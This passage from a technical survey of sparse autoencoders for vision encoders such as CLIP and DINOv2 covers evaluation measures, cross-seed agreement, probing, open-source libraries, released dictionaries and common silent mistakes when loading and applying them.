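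Even strong matches often failed, including 208 of the 512 at layer 6. Li showed why by altering SAEs, keeping every atom but swapping the encoder rows between latents. Each atom then had a match with a cosine similarity of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed, because the latents were active on the wrong tokens.

The conditions for a good match are easiest to see at the edited layer, before later layers transform the change. There, the error between the two contributions is

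$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the atoms, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the latents' values across tokens, and $r$ is the size of the second latent's values relative to the first's. Suppose the atoms are nearly identical ($c = 0.98$) and the latents are equally strong ($r = 1$), but their values have a similarity of only 0.8. The error is then 0.43, well above the limit of 0.25.

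Li added this faster test after seeing the main results. It disagreed with the output test on 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the cosines of the atoms and encoder rows. At DINOv2's layer 6, it took 0.01 seconds per pair, while the output test took about 1.1 seconds. Occasionally the later layers enlarge a small difference. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output, and it kept failing the output test on new images. The faster test is therefore suitable for screening, but an important edit still needs the output test.

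If separate runs divide the same content differently, a combination of latents from the second SAE should reproduce an ablation that no single latent can. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's contributions, but this raised the number of passes at layer 6 only from 304 to 345. Among pairs without a strong match, at most 11 passed in any setting. Even if two SAEs have atoms that span the same subspace, one can reproduce an edit made with the other only if its latents are active on the right tokens.

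### What agreement between runs can establish

Agreement between training runs can reveal structure that plausible descriptions alone would miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2 model. Automatic descriptions of the latents still scored well, but very few latents reappeared across seeds. Repeating this control on an untrained image encoder would show how much of the agreement on CLIP or DINOv2 depends on what the encoder has learned.

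Separate runs can also agree on the wrong atoms. In one of the artificial tests by Choi and colleagues, MP-SAE's dictionaries had an agreement of 0.61 but a recovery of only 0.20. Checking the latent values would have exposed the problem, because their agreement was just 0.04. Across all methods and artificial datasets, latent-value agreement had a correlation of 0.99 with recovery of the true values. Dictionary agreement was a weaker guide to dictionary recovery, with a correlation of 0.90.

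Runs with the same training recipe can make the same errors, such as learning the same absorbed latent. In both the ConSDL and ablation studies, the runs for each encoder also used the same images, so their agreement could reflect a peculiarity of those images. Training the second SAE on different images would be a stricter test.

An ablation that passes the output test may still have a very small effect. The weakest one Li tested at layer 6 changed the encoder's output by only about 0.13% of its length. Anyone relying on such an ablation should report the size of its effect as well as whether it transfers.

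## How recipes are compared

Cross-seed agreement measures whether a recipe learns similar dictionaries from different random seeds. Other properties need separate tests. To test whether a dictionary keeps the information that the encoder uses, researchers put the SAE's reconstruction back into the encoder. To test whether its latents match concepts that people would name, they predict labels from a few latents or match latents to annotated concepts. The recipe that scores best on one of these tests often doesn't score best on another.

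### What R2 and L0 leave out

R2 usually rises with L0, so two recipes can't be ranked from one measurement of each unless one recipe is better on both metrics. Researchers therefore usually train each recipe at several sparsity levels and compare R2 at equal L0. However, R2 counts all variance equally, whether or not the encoder uses it. Suppose activations vary along two directions, lighting with a variance of 9 and bird species with a variance of 1. An SAE that reconstructs only the lighting has an R2 of 0.9. One that keeps the species but loses a third of the lighting variance has an R2 of 0.7, yet only its reconstructions distinguish the species. Wang and colleagues found a milder case on CLIP, where their sparsemax SAE left more variance unexplained than a ReLU SAE but gave higher classification accuracy.

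A lower L0 at the same R2 isn't always an improvement either. In the earlier Dalmatian example, the absorbed dictionary has the lower L0 even though its dog latent doesn't activate on any Dalmatian.

### A baseline without an autoencoder

R2 also depends on the quality of both the atoms and the latent values. In a test by Choi and colleagues on artificial data with 3,072 true atoms, replacing a TopK encoder's latent values with FISTA's raised R2 from 0.812 to 0.920 without changing any atoms.

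Older dictionary-learning methods are a useful baseline because they have no trained encoder. K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, alternates between finding a few atoms for each activation with the dictionary fixed and updating the atoms one at a time. To update an atom, it collects the activations that use it, subtracts what the other atoms contribute and replaces the atom with the main direction of the remainder. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) developed DB-KSVD, which processes the data in batches to handle millions of activations. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, it performed about as well as SAEs, which suggests that SAE training finds reasonably good dictionaries for that model.

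DB-KSVD can serve as the same kind of baseline on DINOv2 if both methods use the same training vectors, dictionary size and $k$. The same solver should also compute the latent values for both dictionaries. Otherwise, a higher R2 for DB-KSVD could come from its slower, more accurate encoding rather than from better atoms. If their R2 scores still differ, the SAE's training is probably the cause. If they don't, a better optimizer is unlikely to help much.

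### Putting the reconstruction back into the encoder

A replacement test runs the encoder up to the SAE's layer, swaps the activations for their reconstruction and lets the remaining layers finish. The researcher then measures the change in the encoder's loss or accuracy. A common summary compares this change with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

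A value of 100% means that the reconstruction works as well as the original activations. Joseph and colleagues ran this test on every layer of CLIP's Base model with 32-pixel patches and sometimes got more than 100%. This was clearest for TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, which they trained on CLS tokens. The loss with the original activations is 6.7622 at every layer, and layer 11 is the last.

| Layer | Variance explained | Loss with the SAE | Loss recovered |
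| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 90% | 6.7621 | 100.03% |
| 8 | 87% | 6.7620 | 100.11% |
| 9 | 85% | 6.7616 | 100.43% |
| 10 | 86% | 6.7604 | 101.19% |
| 11 | 84% | 6.7578 | 102.97% |

Some of the ReLU SAEs trained on all tokens also lowered the loss, at layers 7 to 10 in CLIP's residual stream and at layers 4 to 7 and 10 in the older DINO model. DINO's largest drop was at layer 7, from 1.8854 to 1.8694. But the ReLU SAE trained on CLIP's CLS tokens at layer 11 raised the loss to 6.7853.

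Joseph and colleagues suggest that SAEs remove noise from the activations. The TopK results fit this idea, since the gains grow in the later layers, where the SAE discards more of the variance. But discarding more variance doesn't always help, since the ReLU SAE explained only 65% of the variance at layer 11 and made the loss worse.

For CLIP, the size of the loss points to a less interesting explanation. Guessing evenly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of ln 1000, or 6.908, so CLIP's loss of 6.762 is only slightly better than chance. That is odd for a model that classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly. The likely reason is that the loss uses raw cosine similarities between images and class names, without the factor of about 100 by which CLIP normally multiplies them. When the scores $s$ differ so little, the loss is approximately

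$$L \approx \ln 1000 - (s_{\text{correct}} - \bar{s})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score over all classes. The SAE at layer 11 therefore increased the correct class's lead over the average from about 0.146 to 0.150, or by 3%.

An SAE can lower the loss without changing which class CLIP predicts for any image. Suppose that 6% of the image embedding's squared length lies along directions perpendicular to every class name's embedding. If the SAE removes only that part, every cosine similarity rises by about 3% when CLIP rescales the embedding to length 1. The loss falls, but the classes stay in the same order. This could still be called noise removal, but it wouldn't make CLIP a better classifier. Measuring accuracy with and without the SAE would show whether classification improves, but the published tables list only the loss.

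The DINO results need another explanation, since that model's loss is far below chance. Slightly blurred activations may make its classifier less confident, which lowers the loss on images it gets wrong. The SAEs were also trained on ImageNet, so their reconstructions may pull activations toward patterns common in ImageNet's classes. A test on a different dataset would show whether the gain depends on this overlap. In any case, the largest drop is less than 1% of the original loss.

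Replacement tests can also give misleading scores. The SAE trained on CLIP's patch tokens recovered 100% of the loss at layer 11, but any SAE would have done so, because CLIP does not use the final patch tokens. Similarly, the CLS token holds little information about the image in early layers. At layers 1 to 3, the SAEs recovered 100% of the loss even though only about 5% of the TopK latents were alive. The percentage of loss recovered also becomes unstable when zeroing the activations barely changes the loss. For the output of the last MLP block, Joseph and colleagues report 135.77%, although the loss fell only from 6.762 to 6.759. A comparison of recipes should therefore report accuracy as well as this percentage, and use a layer where bad reconstructions clearly worsen the model's performance.

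### Probing with one or five latents

An SAE can preserve all the information about dogs while spreading it over fifty latents, which makes the dictionary hard to read. Sparse probing tests for this by predicting a label from only a few latents. In the ConSDL study, Choi and colleagues used six datasets: ImageNet's objects, the scenes of SUN397, the dishes of Food-101, the objects of Caltech-256, the textures of DTD and the facial expressions of RAF-DB. They treated each category as a yes-or-no question:

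1. Divide each latent's values by its average value when active, so that strong and weak latents are comparable.
2. On a training set with 50 images per category, find the latents whose average values differ most between images inside and outside the category.
3. For a one-latent probe, rank the test images by the size of the best latent's value. For a five-latent probe, train a logistic regression on the five best latents and rank the images by its output.
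4. Measure how near the top of the ranking the correct images come.

The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to the average precision. If only the first and third of four ranked images are correct, the precision at those two images is 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. A random ranking scores about the category's share of the images, which is 0.001 for an ImageNet category.

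The table compares the recipes at an expansion factor of 16 and an L0 near 128. Each score is an average over the six datasets and three random seeds.

| Recipe | CLIP: R2 | CLIP: one latent | CLIP: five latents | DINOv2: one latent | DINOv2: five latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
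| Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| MP-SAE | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| iSAE | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| ConSDL | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

On CLIP, the best recipe depends on the measure. ConSDL has the lowest R2 but the highest one-latent score, which makes it the best choice for searching photographs with single latents. Its one-latent lead of 0.03 is larger than the variation between seeds, which was about 0.01 for both ConSDL and MP-SAE. MP-SAE has the highest R2 and the highest five-latent score, so it is the better choice for reconstructing embeddings. The one-latent result changes on DINOv2, where ReLU leads, but only by 0.01, which is too small to justify a choice on its own.

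The kinds of labels also affect the ranking. Most of the categories are narrow, such as a particular dish or breed, which favours recipes with narrow latents. ConSDL's latents tend to be narrow. The nested loss in a Matryoshka SAE encourages broad latents, so Matryoshka SAEs might score better on a test with labels such as "animal" or "vehicle".

iSAE's very low one-latent score may partly come from the scoring method. Its latents can be negative, but the one-latent probe ignores the sign. If a latent is strongly positive for dogs and strongly negative for trucks, the probe ranks both kinds of image near the top. The five-latent classifier uses the sign, and iSAE's score on CLIP rises to 0.50.

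Results from language models are a poor guide to these rankings. On 113 text-classification tasks, scored differently, MP-SAE had the worst one-latent results for both Pythia-160M and GPT-2, while iSAE tied for the best on Pythia. The vision comparison also lacks a probe on the encoder's original units or on the full activation, so it can rank SAE recipes but can't show how much any of them improves on using no SAE.

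### Probing with the whole dictionary

A classifier that uses every latent can recover a concept that is split across many of them, so it measures something different. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the final class embeddings of DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet, a convolutional network. They compared ReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs at seven sparsity settings and expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is.

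A linear classifier was trained on each SAE's latents for ImageNet classification, then tested on four datasets with ImageNet categories but different kinds of pictures. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy with the original embedding, followed by the accuracy with the SAE's latents. The SAEs in the table have an expansion factor of 8 and a $\lambda$ of 0.5.

| Encoder | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Art |
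| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 83.2 / 83.8 | 75.0 / 75.5 | 62.2 / 63.4 | 58.2 / 61.8 | 75.2 / 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 / 81.9 | 70.2 / 72.5 | 53.5 / 53.8 | 42.1 / 39.6 | 57.5 / 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 / 78.3 | 68.6 / 66.4 | 28.8 / 25.4 | 5.0 / 2.6 | 27.3 / 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAEs generalize better than the original embeddings, but their results are mixed. With SAE latents, DINOv2 improved on three of the four new collections but lost almost nine points on art, so its average over the four fell from 67.6% to 66.7%. CLIP's average fell from 55.8% to 55.4%. The classifier on the latents has eight times as many inputs as the one on the original embeddings. The extra inputs alone probably don't explain the gains, since SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original embeddings. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning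 might improve the original embeddings' results.

The sparsity rule made little difference to classification. TopK reconstructed unfamiliar images well. Strong sparsity reduced CLIP's accuracy, while DINOv2's held up over a wide range of settings. Using thousands of latents in a classifier may mask differences that appear when latents are probed one at a time.

The study also shows the value of a random control. Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, Olson and colleagues measured coverage, the measure of fit to ImageNet's category tree described earlier. It was above 0.99 for 479 of 491,520 SAE latents, 6 of the same number of random vectors, and none of the encoder's 61,440 original units. SAEs clearly beat chance here, but only 0.1% of their latents passed this threshold.

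### Matching latents to annotated concepts

A probe tests whether a few latents can predict a label. Concept matching also tests whether those latents respond when only the labelled concept changes. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tests for both with CLIP and DINOv2.

The first step reduces each latent to "active" or "inactive" on every image and compares it with human annotations such as "striped belly". One concept may be split over several latents, so Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit builds a small group of latents. It picks the latent that best matches the annotated images, removes the images covered by that latent, and looks for another latent to match the rest. The group counts as active on an image if any of its latents is active. The search ends when adding another latent no longer improves the group's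 F1 score.

For example, suppose that images 1 to 4 out of 8 show a striped belly. One latent is active on images 1 and 2, and another on images 3, 4 and 5. Their separate F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.57. Together they cover all four striped bellies with one false alarm, which gives an F1 of 0.89. (The paper's formula for the final score combines the latents with a logical AND, which would give zero here. The algorithm itself uses OR.)

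A larger dictionary has more features to choose from, so it will match more annotations by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE with random weights. They found that their measure could reliably distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones, which existing measures could not.

The second step uses two sets of synthetic image pairs, synCUB for birds and synCOCO for everyday objects. The images in a pair differ in one attribute, such as a belly that changes from solid to striped. If the matched latents represent these attributes, the "striped" group should switch on and the "solid" group should switch off. The measure, TAPAScore, is high when latents change in the expected direction. A low score can expose a latent that matched "striped belly" only because it is active on the background where striped birds usually sit.

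Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to the edited images. Splitting could explain the lower reliability. A large dictionary may have separate latents for the striped bellies of different species, and these may all fail to respond when the stripes appear on an unfamiliar bird. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes as the best compromise. A higher R2 alone is therefore not a good reason to choose the largest dictionary.

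In annotation-based tests, a latent gets credit only if it matches a labelled concept, so one that detects a clear but unlabelled concept, such as a photographer's watermark, gets none. Reducing latents to active or inactive also ignores how strongly they activate, which could lower the scores of ReLU SAEs with many weak activations. Klotz and colleagues chose this binary measure deliberately, because they consider a latent insufficiently separated if it represents different concepts at different activation strengths.

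### Do the measures agree?

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether these measures reflect one underlying quality, in which case the choice among them would matter little. They compared R2, L0, the monosemanticity score and three measures of dictionary structure with a new measure. They trained SAEs on patch activations from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT, using bird images, the object images of Caltech-101 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

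Chiaburu and colleagues introduced a measure that adapts the autointerpretability score from language models. A captioning model captions each part of an image. A language model then reads the captions from five images that strongly activate a latent, along with the latent's values, and writes an explanation of the latent. Using only that explanation and the captions, a language model predicts the latent's values on five other images that strongly activate it and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. They also checked the measure in a user study.

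The established measures correlated neither with one another nor with the new score. A recipe that scores best on R2 or on the similarity between its atoms may therefore have no advantage in readability. But a low correlation can also come from noisy measurements. If half of the variation in each of two measures is noise, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only 0.5.

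The new score also has weaknesses. It depends on how finely the captioning model divides the image, and the captions may omit visual details that have no simple name. The random images can also make the test easy. If a latent responds only to spaniels, the explanation "dog" would predict high values on the top images and low values on most random ones, so it could score well despite being too broad. A high score is therefore better evidence that a latent has some describable meaning than that the description is exact. This problem is smaller on the bird dataset, because an explanation as broad as "bird" would fit every image.

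### No common benchmark yet

Language-model researchers can use shared tests such as SAEBench and SAE-Probes, the source of the 113 text tasks above. As of early October 2026, vision SAEs don't appear to have an accepted equivalent. Klotz and colleagues propose their matching method and TAPAScore as a default and have released the code and datasets. Chiaburu and colleagues, in a later study, use their own score and different data. Choi and colleagues use six classification datasets, and Joseph and colleagues use the encoder's loss.

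These studies also differ in their encoders, tokens, dictionary sizes and training lengths, so their scores can't be combined into one ranking. A result from one study can still guide a choice if the test resembles the intended use. For example, one-latent probing is relevant to image search, and TAPAScore to detecting a change in a single attribute. Anyone comparing new recipes will need to train the SAEs on the same activations and evaluate them at equal L0. They should also run the same tests on an untrained SAE, because a measure that scores trained and untrained SAEs similarly is weak evidence of what training achieved.

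## Open libraries, released dictionaries and their uses

Someone who wants to study CLIP or DINOv2 with an SAE may not have to train one, because several groups have published trained dictionaries. Three open-source libraries help people use these dictionaries or make new ones. Prisma works inside the running encoder, saev manages activations stored on disk, and Overcomplete starts from activations the user has already collected.

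### Prisma: hooks inside the encoder

Sonia Joseph created Prisma to bring standard methods for studying language models to other kinds of models, starting with vision (*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, the project's founding post). Prisma has named hook points for more than 75 vision and video transformers, and the user can read or replace the activation at each one. For example, `hook_resid_post` at layer 8 is the residual stream after that layer, and `hook_mlp_out` is the output of the layer's MLP before it is added to the residual stream.

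*Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* (2025), a post by one of Prisma's contributors, lists several experiments that the hooks support. Activation patching copies an activation from the model's run on one image into its run on another to test whether that activation causes a difference in the output. Direct logit attribution splits a class score into the amounts contributed by each of the encoder's components. The contributor also worked on a native version of CLIP's text encoder and on evaluating SAEs.

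Prisma can train SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder predicts a block's output from its input, so its latents describe a computation rather than a single activation. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers. Prisma also provides very small vision transformers for people with little computing power to practise on. These are among the 372 models that Prisma-Multimodal lists on Hugging Face, of which more than 80 are SAEs.

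The published results and the released files don't always describe the same training. Joseph and colleagues list one pass over ImageNet, which is about 313 updates for CLS tokens. *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, the model card (the page that documents a released model) for the layer 11 TopK SAE, lists 110 million training images in batches of 4,096, which is 26,899 updates, or about 86 passes. Its explained variance of 84.2% matches the published result, so this is probably the same SAE, trained far more than the paper implies.

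At layer 8, the card and the paper describe different SAEs. The card, *CLIP-B-32 Sparse Autoencoder x64 vanilla* (Joseph, 2024), documents a ReLU SAE trained for ten passes, with an L0 of 511 and an explained variance of 87.6%. The all-token SAE in the paper has an L0 of 1,571 and explains 98.2% of the variance. To reproduce a published number, a user therefore has to find the matching file as well as the right layer.

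Some file names on the Prisma-Multimodal page appear to include the dictionary's L0 and percentage of variance explained. For example, one ends in `Spatial_max_10-hook_resid_post-90.03951-72`, and the paper reports an L0 of 89 and 72% of variance explained for patch tokens at layer 10. Another file has the word "vanilla" in its name, which normally means ReLU, but lists an L0 of exactly 64.0, which suggests TopK. The configuration stored with the weights is a safer guide to the sparsity rule than the file name.

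### saev: activations on disk

The NLP Group at Ohio State University (OSU), which includes Stevens, develops saev. Its guide, *Package saev*, divides a project into six steps. The software stores the activations, trains the SAEs and finds the images that activate each latent most. The user then forms a hypothesis about a latent, builds a dataset that could refute it and runs the test, with some support from the code.

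saev stores activations in shards, which are files with a limited number of vectors each. In one of the guide's examples, the limit is 500,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or about 2 GB per shard. A separate file records how the activations were made, so that later steps can use the same settings.

Reading shards from disk is often slower than training an SAE on them, so saev reads each batch once and uses it to train several SAEs on the same GPU. With three sparsity penalties and two expansion factors, for example, it trains six SAEs in parallel. Settings that change the batch, such as its size, require a separate group of runs.

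To display a latent, saev finds the 128 patches where the latent is most active and saves each image they come from once, with a heat map. This works well for latents that respond to small details. But all 128 patches for a sky latent could come from a single photograph divided into 196 patches, so the user would see only one example. Selecting the most active patch from each image first would give a more varied display.

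The guide and its examples cover CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, and users can add other encoders. The training example uses a ReLU SAE. Stevens and colleagues release the software under the MIT license, which allows commercial use and modification as long as users keep the copyright notice.

The paper and the code differ most in how they normalize activations. In the paper, Stevens and colleagues subtract the mean activation and scale each vector to length 1. According to the guide, saev's normalization options have a bug and should be switched off. The guide's example for loading a trained SAE passes in raw activations.

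The documentation also mixes versions. The loading example imports `saev.activations`, but the guide lists `saev.data`, not `saev.activations`, among its modules. In later documentation, OSU NLP Group's *saev*, every task starts from the script `launch.py`, while the package on PyPI, the standard index of Python software, is still version 0.1.0 and uses older commands. Anyone who publishes results should record the exact commit (the saved state of the code) they used.

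### Overcomplete: many methods on one set of activations

The Kempner Institute's *Overcomplete* is a smaller research library written by Thomas Fel. It takes a table with one activation vector per row, so it works with any encoder, but the user has to collect the activations. It offers ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and archetypal SAEs, as well as older factorization methods such as Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF, which makes it convenient for comparing methods on the same data. It also includes tools for visualization, measuring a dictionary's properties and attributing a model's output to concepts.

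The introductory example trains 16,000 latents with $k = 10$ in about ten lines of code, but it is a poor template for a full experiment on a vision encoder. It loads all the activations into memory, which is practical for ImageNet's CLS tokens (3.9 GB) but not for all its tokens (775 GB). It also doesn't center the activations, and it trains on reconstruction error with no auxiliary loss for dead latents. On an encoder with a large average activation, copying the example could leave much of the dictionary unused.

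The archetypal classes need care too, because the user has to supply the centroids. The documentation's example uses random numbers as placeholders, and a dictionary built from those would lack the intended link to real activations. A learnable multiplier, on by default, also lets atoms extend beyond the convex hull of the centroids. The public code lacks the standardization step that the archetypal paper describes, so the user has to add it. The default sparsity for the TopK version is 10%, according to the Kempner Institute's documentation. If this means a tenth of the latents, an SAE with 10,000 latents would use 1,000 for each 768-dimensional vector, so it is better to set $k$ explicitly.

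The files for the PyPI release, version 0.3.0, were built with Python 3.14.0, which came out in October 2025, so the release can't be older than that. The README links to a notebook for archetypal SAEs, but the documentation site still lists the notebook as "coming soon".

| | Prisma | saev | Overcomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user starts with | An encoder and images | An encoder and a large image folder | Activation vectors |
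| Encoders | More than 75 vision and video transformers | CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 in the examples; others can be added | Any |
| Types of dictionary | SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders | ReLU SAEs in the examples | Five or more SAE types, NMF methods |
| Best suited to | Tests inside the encoder | Training many SAEs on large image sets | Comparing dictionary-learning methods |
| Signs of upkeep | Dictionary updates from April to June 2025 | Documentation newer than the PyPI package | Release from October 2025 or later |
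| Check first | Which training run a file comes from | Normalization and code version | Centering, memory use and default $k$ |

The saev library is under the MIT license, while the other libraries are covered by their own license files. A trained dictionary can have its own license too; OSU NLP Group's *SAE for Meta's DINOv2 ViT-B/14 trained on ImageNet-1K Activations*, for example, is also under the MIT license.

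### Released dictionaries

OSU NLP Group's *SAE-V* collection has three dictionaries, one each for CLIP, DINOv2 and BioCLIP, a CLIP-style encoder for photographs of organisms. The BioCLIP dictionary was trained on images from iNaturalist, so it may suit biologists better than one trained on ImageNet. The insect dictionary in *SAE Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, by Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues, is even more specialized.

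Bohacek's *RA-SAE-DINOv2-32k* is a relaxed archetypal SAE with 32,000 latents, five of which are active per token. It was trained for 50 passes over ImageNet, or about 17 billion tokens, which took roughly 24 hours on three H100 GPUs. The model card lists random (Xavier) initialization for "the weights" without distinguishing the encoder from the archetypal mixing weights. The distinction matters to the stability dispute because each atom starts at a centroid in the original pseudocode.

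For CLIP's Large model, *CLIP ViT L scope* provides SAEs for the residual stream, each trained on 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million web images. It includes checkpoints saved about every 100 million tokens, which would let researchers study when latents appear or die during training. The card lists an expansion factor of 16, but 65,536 latents on a 1,024-dimensional residual stream is a factor of 64.

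The table lists released dictionaries first. The last two rows give settings for dictionaries that a user can train. A dash means the card or collection page gives no value. "Second-last" refers to layer 11 of 12.

| Source | Encoder and layer | Tokens | Images | SAE type and latents | Reported quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joseph and colleagues (Prisma) | CLIP Base with 32-pixel patches, every layer | All, patches or CLS | ImageNet | ReLU, 49,152 | Last layer, all tokens: L0 1,405, 98.4% explained |
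| Joseph and colleagues (Prisma) | Same encoder, every layer | CLS | ImageNet | TopK with k = 64, 49,152 | Last layer: 84.2% explained |
| Joseph and colleagues (Prisma) | DINO Base, every layer | All | ImageNet | ReLU | L0 from 507 to 1,105 |
| OSU NLP Group | CLIP Base with 16-pixel patches, second-last | Patches | ImageNet | ReLU, 24,576 | – |
| OSU NLP Group | DINOv2 Base, second-last | Patches | ImageNet | ReLU, 24,576 | – |
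| OSU NLP Group | BioCLIP Base | – | iNaturalist 2021 | 24,576 | – |
| Pahuja and colleagues | DINOv2 Base, second-last | Patches | BIOSCAN-5M | 24,576 | – |
| Bohacek | DINOv2 with registers | All 261 | ImageNet | Archetypal TopK with k = 5, 32,000 | – |
| *CLIP ViT L scope* | CLIP Large, several layers | All 257 | LAION-2B | TopK with k = 32, 65,536 | – |
| Lim and colleagues (PatchSAE) | CLIP Base with 16-pixel patches, second-last | All 197 | ImageNet | ReLU, 49,152 | L0 149; zero-shot accuracy 64.8%, against 68.3% without the SAE |
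| Zaigrajew and colleagues | CLIP Large and Base, final embedding | One vector per image | CC3M | TopK and Matryoshka, 6,144 for the main Large models | Large, Matryoshka with reverse weighting: 0.7% unexplained |
| Varma and colleagues | DINOv2 Small, layer 8 | Four different token sets | ImageNet | TopK with k = 6, 2,048 | Up to 80.9% explained |
| Daujotas | CLIP embeddings with 1,280 dimensions | One vector per image | LAION-2B, 5 million images | 81,920 | L0 about 60, 65% explained, 26% dead |
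| *Settings:* Pach and colleagues | CLIP Large, layer 22 and others | CLS | ImageNet | BatchTopK and Matryoshka, 1,024 to 65,536 | R2 of 76.8% for BatchTopK with 16,384 latents |
| *Settings:* Choi and colleagues (ConSDL) | CLIP and DINOv2 Base, second-last | All | ImageNet | ConSDL, 3,072 to 12,288 | CLIP, largest size, L0 near 128: R2 of 92% |

For Pach and colleagues' dictionaries, the repository *sae for vlm* contains scripts that compute monosemanticity scores, analyze the Matryoshka hierarchy and steer LLaVA.

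For a new project, how well a dictionary suits the task matters more than these scores. The final-embedding dictionaries from Zaigrajew and colleagues are convenient for searching photographs by named concepts because they come with scores that match each latent to a vocabulary of 20,000 words. PatchSAE and the CLIP dictionary from saev are better starting points for finding where in a photograph a latent is active. Prisma's set is useful for following changes across layers, though its ReLU SAEs are very dense.

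### Loading a dictionary and reading an image

The CLIP dictionary from saev makes a good worked example, because each step is visible. The following code assumes a version of saev that still has the `activations` module and a local copy of the weights in `sae.pt`:

```python
import torch
import saev.nn
import saev.activations as activations
from PIL import Image

name = "ViT-B-16/openai"
prepare = activations.make_img_transform("clip", name)
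clip = activations.make_vit("clip", name)
encoder = activations.RecordedVisionTransformer(
    clip, n_patches=196, cls_token=True, layers=[10]
).eval()
sae = saev.nn.load("sae.pt").eval()

photo = Image.open("bird.jpg").convert("RGB")
with torch.no_grad():
    _, recorded = encoder(prepare(photo)[None])
    patches = recorded[:, 0, 1:, :]
    rebuilt, latents, _ = sae(patches)

strongest = latents[0].max(dim=0).values.topk(10).indices
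maps = latents[0].reshape(14, 14, -1)
```

The code does the following:

1. It prepares the photograph as CLIP expects, which includes resizing it and adjusting the pixel values.
2. It runs CLIP and records the activations of layer 10. Because saev counts from 0, this is the eleventh of the 12 layers.
3. It selects the only recorded layer and drops the first token, which is the CLS token. The result has 196 patch vectors of 768 numbers.
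4. It runs the SAE, which returns the reconstruction and a value for each of the 24,576 latents at every patch.
5. It finds the ten latents with the highest value on any patch and arranges all values in a 14 × 14 grid.

The numbers in `strongest` have no meaning yet. To interpret latent 5,120, for example, the user runs the SAE on a large image collection and looks at the photographs where that latent is most active. If they all show red beaks, the map `maps[:, :, 5120]` should be brightest on the beak in the new photograph. Photographs with weaker activations are also worth checking, because a latent can respond strongly to red beaks and weakly to red objects of all kinds.

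Storing every latent value at 32 bits takes about 19 MB per photograph, or about 25 TB for all of ImageNet. Almost all of these values are zero, so saving only the indices and values of the active latents takes far less space, as does saving only the images that activate each latent most strongly.

Bohacek's dictionary needs less code. The user loads it through Hugging Face's `AutoModel` class and passes a photograph to `encode_images`, which handles the intermediate steps. The drawback is that the option `trust_remote_code=True` downloads and runs Python code from the model's page. Pinning the repository version prevents this code from changing between runs, and reading the code first is a sensible precaution.

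### Mistakes that cause no error message

An SAE accepts any vector of the right length, so the wrong input usually gives plausible numbers instead of an error.

**Hook point.** In a Base model, the activations of every layer and the output of every MLP have 768 dimensions, so an SAE will run on any of them, even one it wasn't trained on. Libraries also number layers differently. For example, layer 11 in PatchSAE is layer 10 in Prisma and saev. Giving the hook's full name and the number of layers after it removes the ambiguity.

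**Centering.** Failing to center activations can change which latents an SAE selects. Suppose the five-atom dictionary from the background section expects centered activations and has no bias of its own, and the average activation is (4, 0, 0). An image with the activation (5, 2, 3) should enter the SAE as (1, 2, 3). TopK with $k = 2$ then selects latents 3 and 4, with values of 3.0 and 2.2. If the user forgets to subtract the average, TopK selects latents 1 and 4 instead, with values of 5.0 and 4.6, and omits latent 3, which should be the strongest. Zaigrajew and colleagues' files are in separate folders for centered and uncentered input, so users can tell from the folder name whether to subtract the average.

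**Scale.** In a ReLU SAE, a latent with a bias of −0.2 and a dot product of 0.1 with the input should be inactive. If the SAE was trained on vectors of length 1 but the input is the same vector scaled to length 30, the dot product is 3.0 and the latent has a value of 2.8. Many latents may switch on in this way. The mistake is harder to notice with TopK, because the number of active latents stays the same. Fixed thresholds cause a similar problem. Pahuja and colleagues count a latent as active on a patch if its value exceeds 0.9, a threshold that makes sense only for the unscaled activations they trained on.

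**Encoder checkpoint.** Prisma's CLIP SAEs were trained on activations from a version of CLIP that LAION trained on DataComp, an open collection of images and captions. OpenAI's CLIP model with 32-pixel patches has the same number of layers, tokens and dimensions, but training gave the two models different internal directions. There is therefore no reason to expect a latent that responds to dogs in one model to respond to dogs in the other.

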